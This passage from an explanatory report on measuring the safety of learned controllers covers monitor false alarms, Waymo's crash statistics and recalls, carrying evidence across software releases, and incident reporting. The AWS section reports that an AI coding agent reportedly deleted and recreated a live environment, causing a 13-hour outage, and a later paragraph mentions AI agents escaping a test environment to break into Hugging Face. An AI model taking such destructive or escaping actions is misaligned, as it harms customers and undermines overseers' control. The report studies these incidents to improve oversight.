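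Operators' overrides are worth recording, along with the reason for each. A sudden increase may mean that operators have noticed something the sensors don't measure. A decrease may mean either that the controller has improved or that operators have stopped checking it.

Finally, the utility has to watch outcomes such as pressure at customers' taps, reservoir levels, pump starts and complaints. These usually change later than the other signs, because stored water masks the effects of many bad commands, but they can reveal errors that every internal measure misses. Pressure gauges that the controller doesn't use are particularly valuable, as they can expose a false reading that the controller and its monitors have accepted.

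### False alarms

A sensitive monitor produces many false alarms for each true one when failures are rare. If it wrongly flags 1% of safe commands, the utility will get about 58 false alarms a day, or about 1,200 over the 21 days between unsafe commands, and at most one true alarm. Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 120 false alarms in that period. To produce only one, the monitor could wrongly flag no more than about one in 120,000 safe commands.

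Operators who receive 58 false alarms a day will probably stop investigating them. Handing control to the fallback at every alarm avoids this problem, but if each false alarm put one station on its old timer for an hour, the timers would be in control for about 12% of station-hours. Each handover could also disturb the pressure, a problem that Google's smooth transfer between controllers addresses.

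The utility could instead require three alarms in a row before anyone acts. This would cut a 1% false alarm rate to one in a million only if false alarms were independent, and they usually aren't, because a stuck sensor or an unusual afternoon affects several readings in succession. The rule also delays the response by ten minutes, which may be too long when pressure is already falling.

It makes sense to match the response to the strength of the evidence. Engineers could review input drift and model uncertainty each week, repeated crossings of the warning line would alert the operator on duty, and the safety limit would take effect immediately, without human approval.

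To judge a monitor, the utility has to check the commands it didn't flag as well as those it did. Salako and Muhammad describe a precedent in an American field trial of safety warnings in connected cars. The trial recorded vehicle data ten times a second along with video, and analysts sorted the results into valid alerts, false alerts, missed alerts and cases where the system had correctly given no alert. The utility could have engineers review a random sample of unflagged commands every month, with extra samples from storms and other difficult conditions.

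### Why a human supervisor may be too late

Many owners treat a person in the control room as the last safeguard. Whether that person can help depends first on how much time they have. K-water reported that operators needed more than 30 minutes to respond to a sudden change in water quality. If the utility's operators in the reservoir example also needed 30 minutes to notice an alarm, work out the cause and start a pump, the level would fall for 45 minutes instead of 15. It would drop by 0.45 metres, so the alarm would have to sound at a reading of 2.55 metres.

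The night shift normally lets the reservoir fall to 2.5 metres, so this alarm would sound on most nights. The utility could give its operators more time by keeping the reservoirs fuller, but would lose some of the savings from pumping when electricity is cheap. At a station that pumps straight into the mains, with no reservoir, pressure could fall within a minute or two, so only an automatic trip would be fast enough.

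Operators will also get little practice. If five operators share the shifts equally, each will be on duty for an unsafe command only about once every 104 days, even with a controller exactly at Claim A's bound, and safety limits will block most of these commands before the operator has to act. Automation bias makes operators more likely to believe the controller's reports when they are wrong. In a storm, alarms may also arrive from many stations at once.

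People are still needed for slower problems, such as a gradual rise in limit activations or a pattern of complaints from one district. They also decide when to take the controller out of service. The utility could run on the old system at regular intervals to keep operators in practice and check that the fallback still works. Luo and colleagues used a similar schedule to compare energy use, alternating daily between the learned and conventional controllers.

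If the utility wants to count its operators as a further safeguard in Claim B, it has to test them too. Unannounced drills, including some at night, should measure the time from the first alarm until pressure recovers. Thirty successful drills in a row would support only the claim that operators fail no more than about one time in ten.

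## Operating records, human benchmarks and software changes

Once a learned controller is in full service, its operating records can provide more evidence than any trial. Waymo's driverless taxis have one of the largest public records of this kind. According to Waymo, they had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. The company reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. Both percentages depend on an estimate of how often people would have crashed on the same streets.

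### How Waymo builds its human benchmark

Waymo starts with police crash records and official estimates of how many miles people drive in the counties where its cars operate. It keeps only the data for passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, leaving out freeways.

The benchmark for human drivers depends heavily on location. It is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, which is 90% below the local benchmark but would be only 66% below the one for Phoenix. Crash rates also vary within a city and are generally higher in dense districts. Waymo therefore divides each city into small cells and weights the human crash rate in each cell by the miles its own cars drove there.

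The benchmark counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide, together they have had one crash in 200 miles, but each has crashed once in 100 miles. A taxi fleet's crash rate is calculated the second way, because the fleet counts every crash that one of its cars is in but only its own cars' miles. Comparing it with one crash per 200 miles would make the fleet look twice as bad as it is. For the whole United States in 2022, the two methods give 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

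The road-safety regulator NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. Waymo corrects for this by dividing the recorded number of human injury crashes by 0.68, which raises it by 47%. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers would fall from 82% to about 74%, so most of the reduction doesn't depend on it. Waymo makes no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

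The benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. People crash more often per mile late at night, so the comparison understates Waymo's relative safety if its taxis do more of their driving at night than other cars do, and overstates it if they do less.

### Three serious crashes

The approximate number of crashes can be calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes. For example, if a 94.8% reduction equals 55 fewer serious crashes, about 58 were expected and three were observed.

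| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Three crashes are few enough for chance to matter. The 95% confidence interval for the expected number is 0.62 to 8.77. If the true number were 0.62, three or more crashes would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 8.77, three or fewer would be equally unlikely. Over 271.3 million miles, this works out to 0.2 to 3.2 serious crashes per 100 million miles, compared with about 21 for human drivers, a reduction of 85% to 99%. The interval for injury crashes is narrower, about 79% to 85%, because there were many more of them.

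These intervals account only for chance. Waymo takes the severity of an injury from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" if it can't get the report before publication. If, hypothetically, three such cases later proved serious, the count would double to six and the interval would widen to 77–96%. This would still be a large improvement on human drivers.

The improvement varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, while human drivers would have had 169. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. The counts include crashes that other drivers caused.

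### The insurance institute's study

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, made its own comparison in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It used the crash reports that Waymo, Cruise, Zoox and other companies sent to NHTSA from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed hundreds of duplicate records, along with incidents that happened off public roads, happened without the automation engaged or were not real crashes, which left 736 crashes.

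For each one, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered yes if an airbag had deployed, and no if, for example, someone had complained of pain but left the scene. Only 22% of the crashes qualified. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver, which had covered about 50 million miles, so the rate was

64 / 50 = 1.28 crashes per million miles.

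IIHS puts this rate 68% below the rate for human drivers in the same places, which implies a human rate of about 4 per million miles.

The two studies handle unreported crashes in opposite ways. Waymo adds an estimate of them to the human count, while IIHS removes from the driverless count the crashes that people wouldn't have reported. IIHS finds 81% fewer injury crashes and Waymo finds 82% fewer. This agreement is good evidence that neither correction is badly wrong, but the studies aren't fully independent. Both rely on the companies' crash reports and on mileage that Waymo supplies, and Waymo lists IIHS's chief research officer among its research partners.

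Allowing only for chance, the overall reduction could be anywhere from about 59% to 75%. The researchers' judgement of which crashes were worth reporting may affect the estimate more. If they had counted 50% more crashes for Waymo, the reduction would have been 52%.

The results differ widely between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the cars had driven relatively little. A small sample can easily produce such a result by chance. If human drivers would have had five crashes over the same distance (an invented figure), equally safe cars would usually have between one and ten, or anywhere from 80% fewer to twice as many. The Austin figure is therefore almost no evidence of whether the cars were safer there. Waymo's later record for the city, up to June 2026, shows 84%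 fewer injury crashes.

San Francisco is harder to explain. Waymo (2025) points out in the release notes for its crash data that California's police records systematically omit many crashes that only damage property. Because IIHS's overall rate includes such crashes, the omission would make human drivers there look safer than they are. But Los Angeles is in the same state and shows a much larger reduction, so the omission can't be the whole explanation.

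### Objections to the record

A fair objection is that nearly all the data come from Waymo, which writes its own crash reports and counts its own miles. Waymo replies that federal rules require the crash reports and that NHTSA can act against a company that leaves crashes out. Waymo also publishes its data files, so outsiders can repeat the calculations, and its release notes list corrections, such as to eight crashes that an earlier file had wrongly marked as causing no injury. No rule requires companies to publish their mileage, and IIHS notes that Waymo's competitors don't, which makes it impossible to calculate their crash rates.

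Insurance claims provide a partial check, since people outside Waymo file many of them. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re of 25 million miles that found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human-driven cars. The reductions were 86% and 90% when the comparison included only the newest human-driven cars, so the age of ordinary cars explains little of the difference.

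The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Waymo argues that the average is the right comparison for measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody has the mileage data to calculate a rate for sober drivers or taxi drivers alone. That is reasonable, but a robotaxi ride often replaces a ride with a sober professional driver, and for those trips the average is probably too low a standard.

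Waymo chose the cities, and none of them gets much snow. Comparing the cars with local drivers is fair for those streets, but it doesn't show how the cars would do in a snowy city. Waymo also chooses when its cars drive, and since April 2026 it has kept them away from certain roads when the risk of flooding is high. The human benchmark includes people who drive there anyway, and it is unknown how much this affects the comparison.

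The comparison leaves out freeways because Waymo had driven too few miles on them. So the 95% figure doesn't apply to freeway trips, which the company was nonetheless offering by spring 2026.

Some of Waymo's cars drive empty between rides, so there are fewer people in them to injure. The company replies convincingly that airbags deploy in an empty car too, and that crashes with airbag deployments fell by about as much as injury crashes.

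The objection that the record counts only crashes is harder to answer. A car that passes a stopped school bus or enters a closed lane doesn't appear in the comparison unless it hits something. Waymo can reply that the record includes crashes in which other drivers hit its stopped cars, but this answers only part of the objection.

### Why 271 million miles don't pass RAND's test

The record is just short of the 275 million fatality-free miles that RAND calculated for showing that a driverless car is at least as safe as a human driver. The fleet averaged more than three million miles a week over the previous year, and at that rate it would have reached 275 million in July 2026. Reaching that distance is not enough to pass RAND's test, and Waymo doesn't claim to have passed. The company says it has too few miles for a statistically meaningful result on deaths alone.

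The distance RAND calculated applies only if nobody dies. One death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Waymo reports deaths and serious injuries as one category, so its three serious crashes could include a fatal one.

The human death rate in RAND's calculation also covers the whole country, including rural highways and freeways, while Waymo's comparison covers surface streets in five urban areas. The national rate counts people killed rather than vehicles in fatal crashes, the same mismatch as comparing crashes with crashed vehicles. A proper test would use a local rate for vehicles in fatal crashes, and the required distance could then be longer or shorter than 275 million miles.

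The calculation also assumes the failure rate stays constant. Waymo accumulated its miles over many software releases, and a dangerous defect in the newest one may have had only a few weeks to appear.

### The school-bus recall

A software release dated 20 August 2025 introduced a defect of this kind. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo wrote and NHTSA published, explains how. The cars already had features meant to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. As a result, when a car had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes calculated that the car was in the way. The car then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

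Waymo put the release into wide use in mid-September, and the first known incident happened on 22 September. Engineers identified the defect in October, and a fix reached all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. In December the company filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles, which required no garage visits because the cars already had the software update. Waymo knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

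When NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2025, it noted that the cars had passed 100 million miles in July and were adding about two million a week. The defect did not exist before September, so earlier miles could not have revealed it. At that pace, the cars drove roughly 18 million miles on the faulty release in nine weeks and received 12 citations, or one per 1.5 million miles. Averaging those citations over all the miles driven by then gives about one per 11 million, which would have made the faulty release look about seven times better than it was.

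*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Austin's schools had recorded 23 incidents by late January and that a spokesperson said they had continued after the update. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating incidents there on 12 and 14 January.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether an earlier recall solved the problem. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the regulator's filing, which covers 2,895 vehicles. In it, NHTSA reports that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified occurred after 17 November 2025. The total number of incidents is confidential, and opening a query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times'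 *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

The fix may have helped even though most of the incidents came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the period after the fix lasted almost a year and the fleet was growing. To compare the two periods, NHTSA would need the number of times the cars met a stopped school bus in each. Waymo's safety chief told a local television station that the cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. If they had 3,000 a week for 20 school weeks without a citation (invented figures), we could be 95% confident that the rate was at most one citation per 20,000 encounters.

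Citations undercount the incidents, though. The first known incident, on 22 September, didn't lead to a citation, and Waymo found it through its own monitoring. The August release also may not have been the only cause. Blad reports that Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025, which suggests that at least one came before that release. A fix aimed only at the August change might not have prevented incidents with other causes.

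Austin's schools had asked for a simpler remedy, keeping the cars off the road while pupils travelled to and from school. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had done this or planned to. The schools were still asking for it in January. Waymo would have lost some rides by restricting its hours, but the restriction would have protected children at those times without depending on an unproven fix.

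### Flooded roads and closed lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The software detected water that the car might not be able to cross, but the car only slowed down and kept going. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo used weather controls and map changes that same day to keep its cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was likely. Waymo was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed the report in May.

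This recall covered 3,791 vehicles and software going back to March 2022, so the defect may have existed for up to four years before a particular combination of water and speed exposed it. The interim remedy restricted the conditions in which the cars could drive but did not change the driving software. Evidence from dry roads therefore still applies, but any reliability claim now has to exclude the prohibited conditions. It also depends on the forecasts and maps used to keep the cars out of those conditions, and the reliability of these needs to be recorded separately.

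According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one Waymo car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars respond to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, started installing new software on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

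Waymo issued two more recalls on the same day in late November, each covering 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that one followed 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision or injury. Waymo had already stopped freeway trips nationwide after California banned the cars from its freeways, and that suspension is the remedy for now. The other recall concerned cars that didn't stay stopped when police officers signalled them to, which Waymo had apparently corrected with new software before filing.

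The autumn incidents look much like those that the June software was meant to prevent. The June fix may still have worked, because a different defect can produce the same behaviour. Either way, finishing the fix and returning to service was weak evidence that the hazard had gone.

The May incidents also show why a count of cars can mislead. Seven cars made a similar mistake on one day in one region, probably because they all ran the same software and met similar roadworks. Like the failures of 20 pumping stations in one storm, theirs were probably not independent.

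### Carrying evidence from one release to the next

Waymo bases most of its published comparisons on the combined miles from all its software releases. The main reasons it gives are that recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown, and that dividing the record would leave too few crashes for a clear result. Researchers who study emergency braking go further and often combine data on systems from several manufacturers.

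Pooling data across software releases is appropriate for judging whether Waymo's service as a whole has been safer than human drivers. It supports a claim about the current release only if that release fails no more often than earlier ones, and the school-bus defect shows that this can't be assumed. Waymo acknowledges that these are separate questions and relies on pre-release tests and acceptance criteria to decide whether a new release is safe.

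At the other extreme, a company can ignore the old record and start counting again with every release. This is practical for fairly frequent events. On Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have about 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. By the zero-failure formula, a release would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show with 95% confidence that it has a lower rate, which takes about a month at the fleet's recent pace. Showing an 80% reduction would take 70 million miles, or about five months. Confirming the full 95% reduction would take about 270 million miles, as much as the whole record so far, and Waymo would probably have replaced the release long before then.

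Most owners will want something between these extremes. They can give old data partial weight, use it to help form an initial belief about the new version, or compare the two versions directly. Each approach depends on an assumption about what the update changed.

### A pump controller retrained on day 40

Suppose the hypothetical utility's controller runs for 40 days without an unsafe command, and engineers then retrain the model. Claim A needs 62 clean days at 20 stations. If all the earlier data count, the utility can make the claim on day 62, after only 22 days with the new model. If none count, it has to wait until day 102. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

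Counting both models' operating hours together is risky because the old model's good record can hide a worse new model. Twenty-two days without an unsafe command support only an upper bound of about one unsafe command per 3,500 station-hours, nearly three times Claim A's limit. If the old model was flawless and the new one issues unsafe commands at exactly the limit, the new model has about a 35% chance of completing its 22 days without one, whereas the test was supposed to keep that chance at 5%.

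To give partial credit, the utility can count each old hour as a fraction w of a new one. It then reaches Claim A on day

102 − 40w,

which is day 82 if w is one half. Statisticians call the Bayesian version of this method a power prior. The method is easy to apply, but nothing in the calculation says what w should be. If retraining introduced a new defect, the old hours contain no information about it, and any weight above zero is too much.

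Conservative Bayesian inference makes the assumption more explicit. An assessor might be 90% confident that the old model met a goal ten times stricter than Claim A, and 90% confident that, if it did, the new model does too. Together these give 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% confidence in the new model. With the formula by Zhao and colleagues, the new model then needs about 35 clean days, so the utility can make the claim around day 75. (As with RAND's distance, the comparison with the other dates is loose.)

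Both beliefs need evidence. The 40 clean days aren't enough for the first, since a controller that only just meets Claim A has about a 15% chance of producing the same record. Earlier retrainings that did no harm could support the second, but only if the utility had monitored each of those models long enough to know.

| How the first 40 days count | When the utility can make Claim A | What this assumes |
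|---|---|---|
| In full | Day 62 | Retraining didn't raise the failure rate |
| As 81% confidence in the new model | About day 75 | The assessor can defend both 90% beliefs |
| At half weight | Day 82 | An old hour is worth half a new one |
| Not at all | Day 102 | Nothing about the old model |

Replaying recorded readings through the old and new models can help to justify carrying evidence over. If the models give the same command for 98% of the readings, engineers can concentrate on the other 2%, especially any from storms or burst mains. But the models may differ most in conditions that the records don't contain, so 98% agreement doesn't mean that 98% of the evidence carries over. If the engineers retrained on summer data, the new model might behave differently in frost, and a replay of summer readings wouldn't reveal it.

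It is just as risky to assume that an update affects only the function it was meant to change. Waymo's cars already had features for priority vehicles, and their behaviour around school buses changed because engineers had altered a different part of the software. It would have been wrong to rely on those features' earlier record just because nobody had changed them. The utility would need to test how the changed model interacts with everything that uses its output.

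Retraining often follows a failure, and a utility that counts the old model's hours must also count its failures. Leaving out a failure because it has been fixed assumes that the fix worked, which the test should establish. Suppose the old model issued one unsafe command on day 30 of its 40 days, and the engineers retrained it to correct the cause. If the utility keeps the old data, it needs 99 days in total, provided its plan allowed for one failure from the start. Starting again with the new model takes until day 102, so keeping the old data saves only three days.

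A utility that retrains every 40 days and does not count old data will never collect enough hours to support Claim A. It could keep each model in service for at least 62 days, or test the next model in shadow operation while the current one runs the pumps. Urgent fixes would still interrupt this schedule. After each fix, the utility should either say that its claim is unproven for the new version or state a weaker claim that the available hours support.

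Evidence about separate safety limits carries over more easily. The pressure trips contain no part of the model, so the 3,000 trip tests behind Claim B remain valid after retraining as long as nobody has changed the trips. But engineers need to check again that the trips are independent of the controller, because the new model may start relying on a sensor that a trip also uses.

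## Counting and investigating incidents

Each unsafe command issued by the hypothetical utility's controller adds one to the count for Claim A. Investigating the event can also show how the controller fails, what contributed to the failure and whether an earlier repair worked. But incident records can't give a failure rate unless somebody has also recorded the exposure. Suppose the utility logs 12 unsafe commands in a year and a smaller neighbour logs four (invented figures). The neighbour has fewer incidents but a higher rate, because its controller ran for only 20,000 station-hours. Its rate is 2 per 10,000 station-hours, compared with about 0.7 for the hypothetical utility. Waymo's crashes can be compared with human drivers' crashes only because the company publishes its mileage.

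A single recurrence from the same cause shows that a repair was incomplete, but a period without a recurrence is weaker evidence that the repair worked. If stuck sensors led to four unsafe commands in 100 days, there would be about a 14% chance of 50 days without another such command even if the repair did nothing. For 75 days, the chance would be 5%, assuming that sensors stick as often as before.

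### The AWS Cost Explorer outage

In December 2025, AWS customers in one of the company's two mainland China regions lost access to Cost Explorer, a service for tracking their spending. Two months later, the Financial Times reported that an AI coding agent had caused the outage, and Amazon publicly disputed this.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's account, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make certain changes. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", the setup in which the service ran, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS treated such tools as extensions of the engineers using them, with the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval, although AWS normally required it.

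Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. The Decoder also quotes the company as calling the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. According to Amazon, the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. Afterwards, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

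The two accounts conflict less than the headlines suggested. Both describe an engineer with too much access, and Amazon doesn't deny that its tool was in use. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted the environment. If Kiro did, somebody had either approved the deletion or changed the default setting, but neither account specifies which.

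The number of incidents is unclear. The Financial Times reported a second outage, involving another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", but it had said earlier that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both statements could be true if something broke that customers never saw. Anyone compiling a database would have to decide whether to enter one incident or two.

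### One cause or several

Some incident forms allow only one cause. On such a form, Amazon's investigators would enter "misconfigured access", and the outage would not count as an AI incident. An investigator who believed the newspaper's sources could enter "AI agent" instead, and the statistics would then omit the access problem.

A contributing-factor rule records everything without which the outage would probably not have happened, or would have done less harm. The entry might then look like this:

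| Contributing factor | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent chose to delete the environment instead of making a smaller repair | The newspaper's sources say so, and Amazon hasn't confirmed it |
| The engineer's permissions were too broad | Amazon says so |
| Nobody else had to approve the change | The newspaper says so, and Amazon later made peer review mandatory |

Amazon's argument that any tool could have caused the outage supports listing permissions as a contributing factor, but it doesn't justify leaving out the agent. A careless engineer with the same access could also have deleted the environment, and an investigator would then have listed the engineer's decision as a factor.

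The choice of counting rule can change the statistics a great deal. Suppose a cloud company has 40 outages in a year (all figures invented). An agent made the harmful change in 10 of them, and people made it in the other 30. Permissions were also too broad in eight of the agent's outages and six of the people's.

| Recording rule | Outages attributed to an agent | Outages attributed to access controls |
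|---|---|---|
| One cause, with access controls taking priority | 2 (5%) | 14 (35%) |
| One cause, with the agent taking priority | 10 (25%) | 6 (15%) |
| All contributing factors | 10 (25%) | 14 (35%) |

The same 40 outages make agents look like either a minor or a major problem, depending on which rule the company uses. If it used the first rule and then gave agents far more work, it would probably record most of the additional outages as access problems. NHTSA's survey of car crashes had a similar weakness because it assigned each crash one critical reason, usually the driver.

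Listing contributing factors has drawbacks too. The percentages of incidents involving each factor can add up to more than 100%, which confuses readers, and investigators can pad the list with anything that happened to be present. If an engineer had told Kiro exactly which command to run, the tool's involvement really would have been a coincidence. For each factor, investigators should therefore ask whether the outage would still have happened without it, and record how sure they are of the answer.

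Comparing the risk from agents with the risk from engineers requires knowing how many changes each made. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it has not published either total. Suppose engineers made 100,000 changes and caused 10 outages, while agents made 5,000 and caused two (these figures are also invented). The agents' rate would be four times higher, but if agents were really no more likely than engineers to cause an outage with each change, they would still cause two or more of the 12 outages about 11% of the time.

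### What an incident record should contain

The table below records an invented incident at one of the hypothetical utility's stations. The controller kept two pumps off because a stuck sensor made the reservoir look fuller than it was.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Release 14: model file, code and settings, each with an identifying checksum |
| Authority granted | Could start and stop pumps without approval, but couldn't change the safety limits |
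| Conditions | Storm, night, high electricity tariff |
| Inputs | Level reading stuck at 2.9 metres for 70 minutes while the real level fell to 2.2 |
| Command | "Pumps 1 and 2 off", repeated every five minutes from 02:10 |
| Limit activations | The pressure trip started the standby pump at 03:20 |
| Human action | The operator saw the alarm at 03:27 and restarted both pumps at 03:36 |
| Harm | Low pressure in 40 homes for 20 minutes, with no contamination found |
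| Exposure | 31,200 station-hours on this release, including three storms |
| Cause, with confidence | Stuck sensor (confirmed with a second gauge); no check for a reading that never changes (confirmed); too few stuck sensors in the training data (suspected) |

The authority field would have settled much of the argument about Kiro. It should record what the software was able to do at the time, because this can differ from what its owner intended. The command field should contain the exact command and its time, taken from a log, because people tend to remember events as tidier than they were.

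The cause field comes last because investigators often have to revise it. Keeping it separate from the observations lets someone who disagrees with the conclusion reach a different one from the same record. The confidence labels matter when the utility adds up its incidents. If it counts suspected causes as confirmed, it may spend money on retraining the model when the sensors need replacing.

Engineers repairing a fault can easily destroy the evidence of what caused it, because restarting the controller or loading a new model may erase the old state. They can restore service before they finish investigating, but they should save the model file, settings and recent readings before changing anything. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, the supplier of a system involved in a serious incident must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later analysis of the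 causes.

### Who has to report what

A utility's own records cover only one controller. To learn from failures elsewhere, the utility depends on what the law or professional custom leads other operators to report. Three reporting schemes, one each for cars, AI systems and aircraft, differ mainly in what triggers a report.

| | NHTSA's standing order (US) | EU AI Act, Article 73 | Aviation Safety Reporting System (US) |
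|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a report | A crash on a public road with the automation engaged, or engaged in the 30 seconds before | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | Anything a pilot, controller or mechanic considers a safety problem, including a near miss |
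| Deadline | Five days for severe crashes, otherwise the 15th of the next month | 15 days, or 10 for a death and two for critical infrastructure | None, but 10 days to qualify for protection from penalties |
| Who sees it | NHTSA, then the public, with some details removed | A national authority, then the European Commission | NASA, then the public, without names |
| What goes unreported | Near misses, many minor crashes, mileage | Near misses and disruption that can be reversed | Whatever people miss or choose not to report |

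NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the rules for reporting crashes of automated vehicles. Companies must report a crash within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, if an airbag deploys, if a crash involving a driverless vehicle ends with a tow-away, or if any vehicle in the crash hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car. Less severe crashes of driverless vehicles go into monthly reports if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that amount, the company reports the crash only if its vehicle hit something or was the only one involved. These rules apply even if the crash is only alleged, and a company that fails to report can be fined up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

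Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was inside its operating domain, and the written description of the crash. These are among the most useful parts of an incident record. Without the version, for example, an outsider can't tell whether crashes became more common after an update.

In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep the order as it was and said it planned to make it a permanent regulation. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) rejects requests to collect near misses and fleet mileage, on the grounds that both would increase the burden on companies. It describes the order as an early warning of defects that was not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between technologies. It also declines to require independent checks of each report, because they would delay information that is most useful while the evidence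 is fresh. That is reasonable for an early warning, provided nobody uses the reports to rank safety.

A rule that requires reports only of crashes misses dangerous behaviour that ends without a collision, such as the school-bus incidents. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that in July NHTSA warned developers of "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency workers. NHTSA can still investigate such events, but it has to learn of them from complaints, the press or its own enquiries.

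The European rules cover infrastructure, so they are closer to the hypothetical utility's situation. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the provider (usually the company that developed the system) must report an incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused it or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The deadlines in the table run from the day the provider becomes aware of the incident, and it may send an incomplete report first. The article doesn't require anyone to publish the reports.

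The words "serious and irreversible" could exclude many temporary disruptions. If a controller left a district without water for 13 hours before supply fully recovered, the provider could argue that the disruption was reversible. The event would clearly qualify only if it also caused another listed harm, such as serious illness. DLA Piper (2025) notes that many terms in the Act's definition are undefined or vague.

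It is also doubtful that the duty applies to a pump controller yet. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the rules on them. According to National Law Review, the new date for critical infrastructure is 2 December 2027. The general starting date in *Article 113* is still 2 August 2026, so the reporting duty may formally be in force already, but it probably has little practical effect until the rules that define a high-risk system are also in force.

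The same law narrowed the definition of a safety component, and the Act's high-risk category for water and power supplies covers only such components. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that software used solely for optimisation or efficiency no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A pump controller that can cut off the water would still seem to qualify, even if its supplier describes it as a way to save electricity.

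Reporting can depend heavily on which law applies. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) use the attack to argue for better information-sharing requirements. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the attack had to be reported in the EU but that future incidents may not have to be.

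### Near misses

NASA has collected voluntary reports of near misses in American aviation since 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which it runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within 10 days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence, unless the violation involved an accident or a crime. NASA removes names before releasing reports, and the FAA generally can't use a report to punish the person who sent it.

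This arrangement encourages people to describe their own mistakes, which a regulator with the power to fine them would rarely hear about. But NASA warns against using the number of reports to estimate how common a problem is. A hundred reports of one kind of mistake suggest it happened at least about a hundred times. An increase in reports may mean flying has become more dangerous or that more pilots are reporting.

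A learned controller can't report its own near misses, as pilots can to NASA, so its owner has to find them in the logs. At the hypothetical utility, a near miss would be an unsafe command that a safety limit blocked or that stored water made harmless. These commands are already counted under Claim A. A shared reporting scheme would let utilities with similar controllers compare near misses. The stuck-sensor incident would be a good one to submit, because the American order wouldn't cover it and the European article probably wouldn't either. Utilities should also submit their station-hours, so that a large, careful utility doesn't look worse than a small one that rarely checks its logs.

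Near misses can't be converted into expected accidents at a fixed ratio, because some come much closer to causing harm than others. A pump that starts ten minutes late when the reservoir is full and a pump that fails to start when the reservoir is nearly empty may both count as a near miss.

### The bias of public databases

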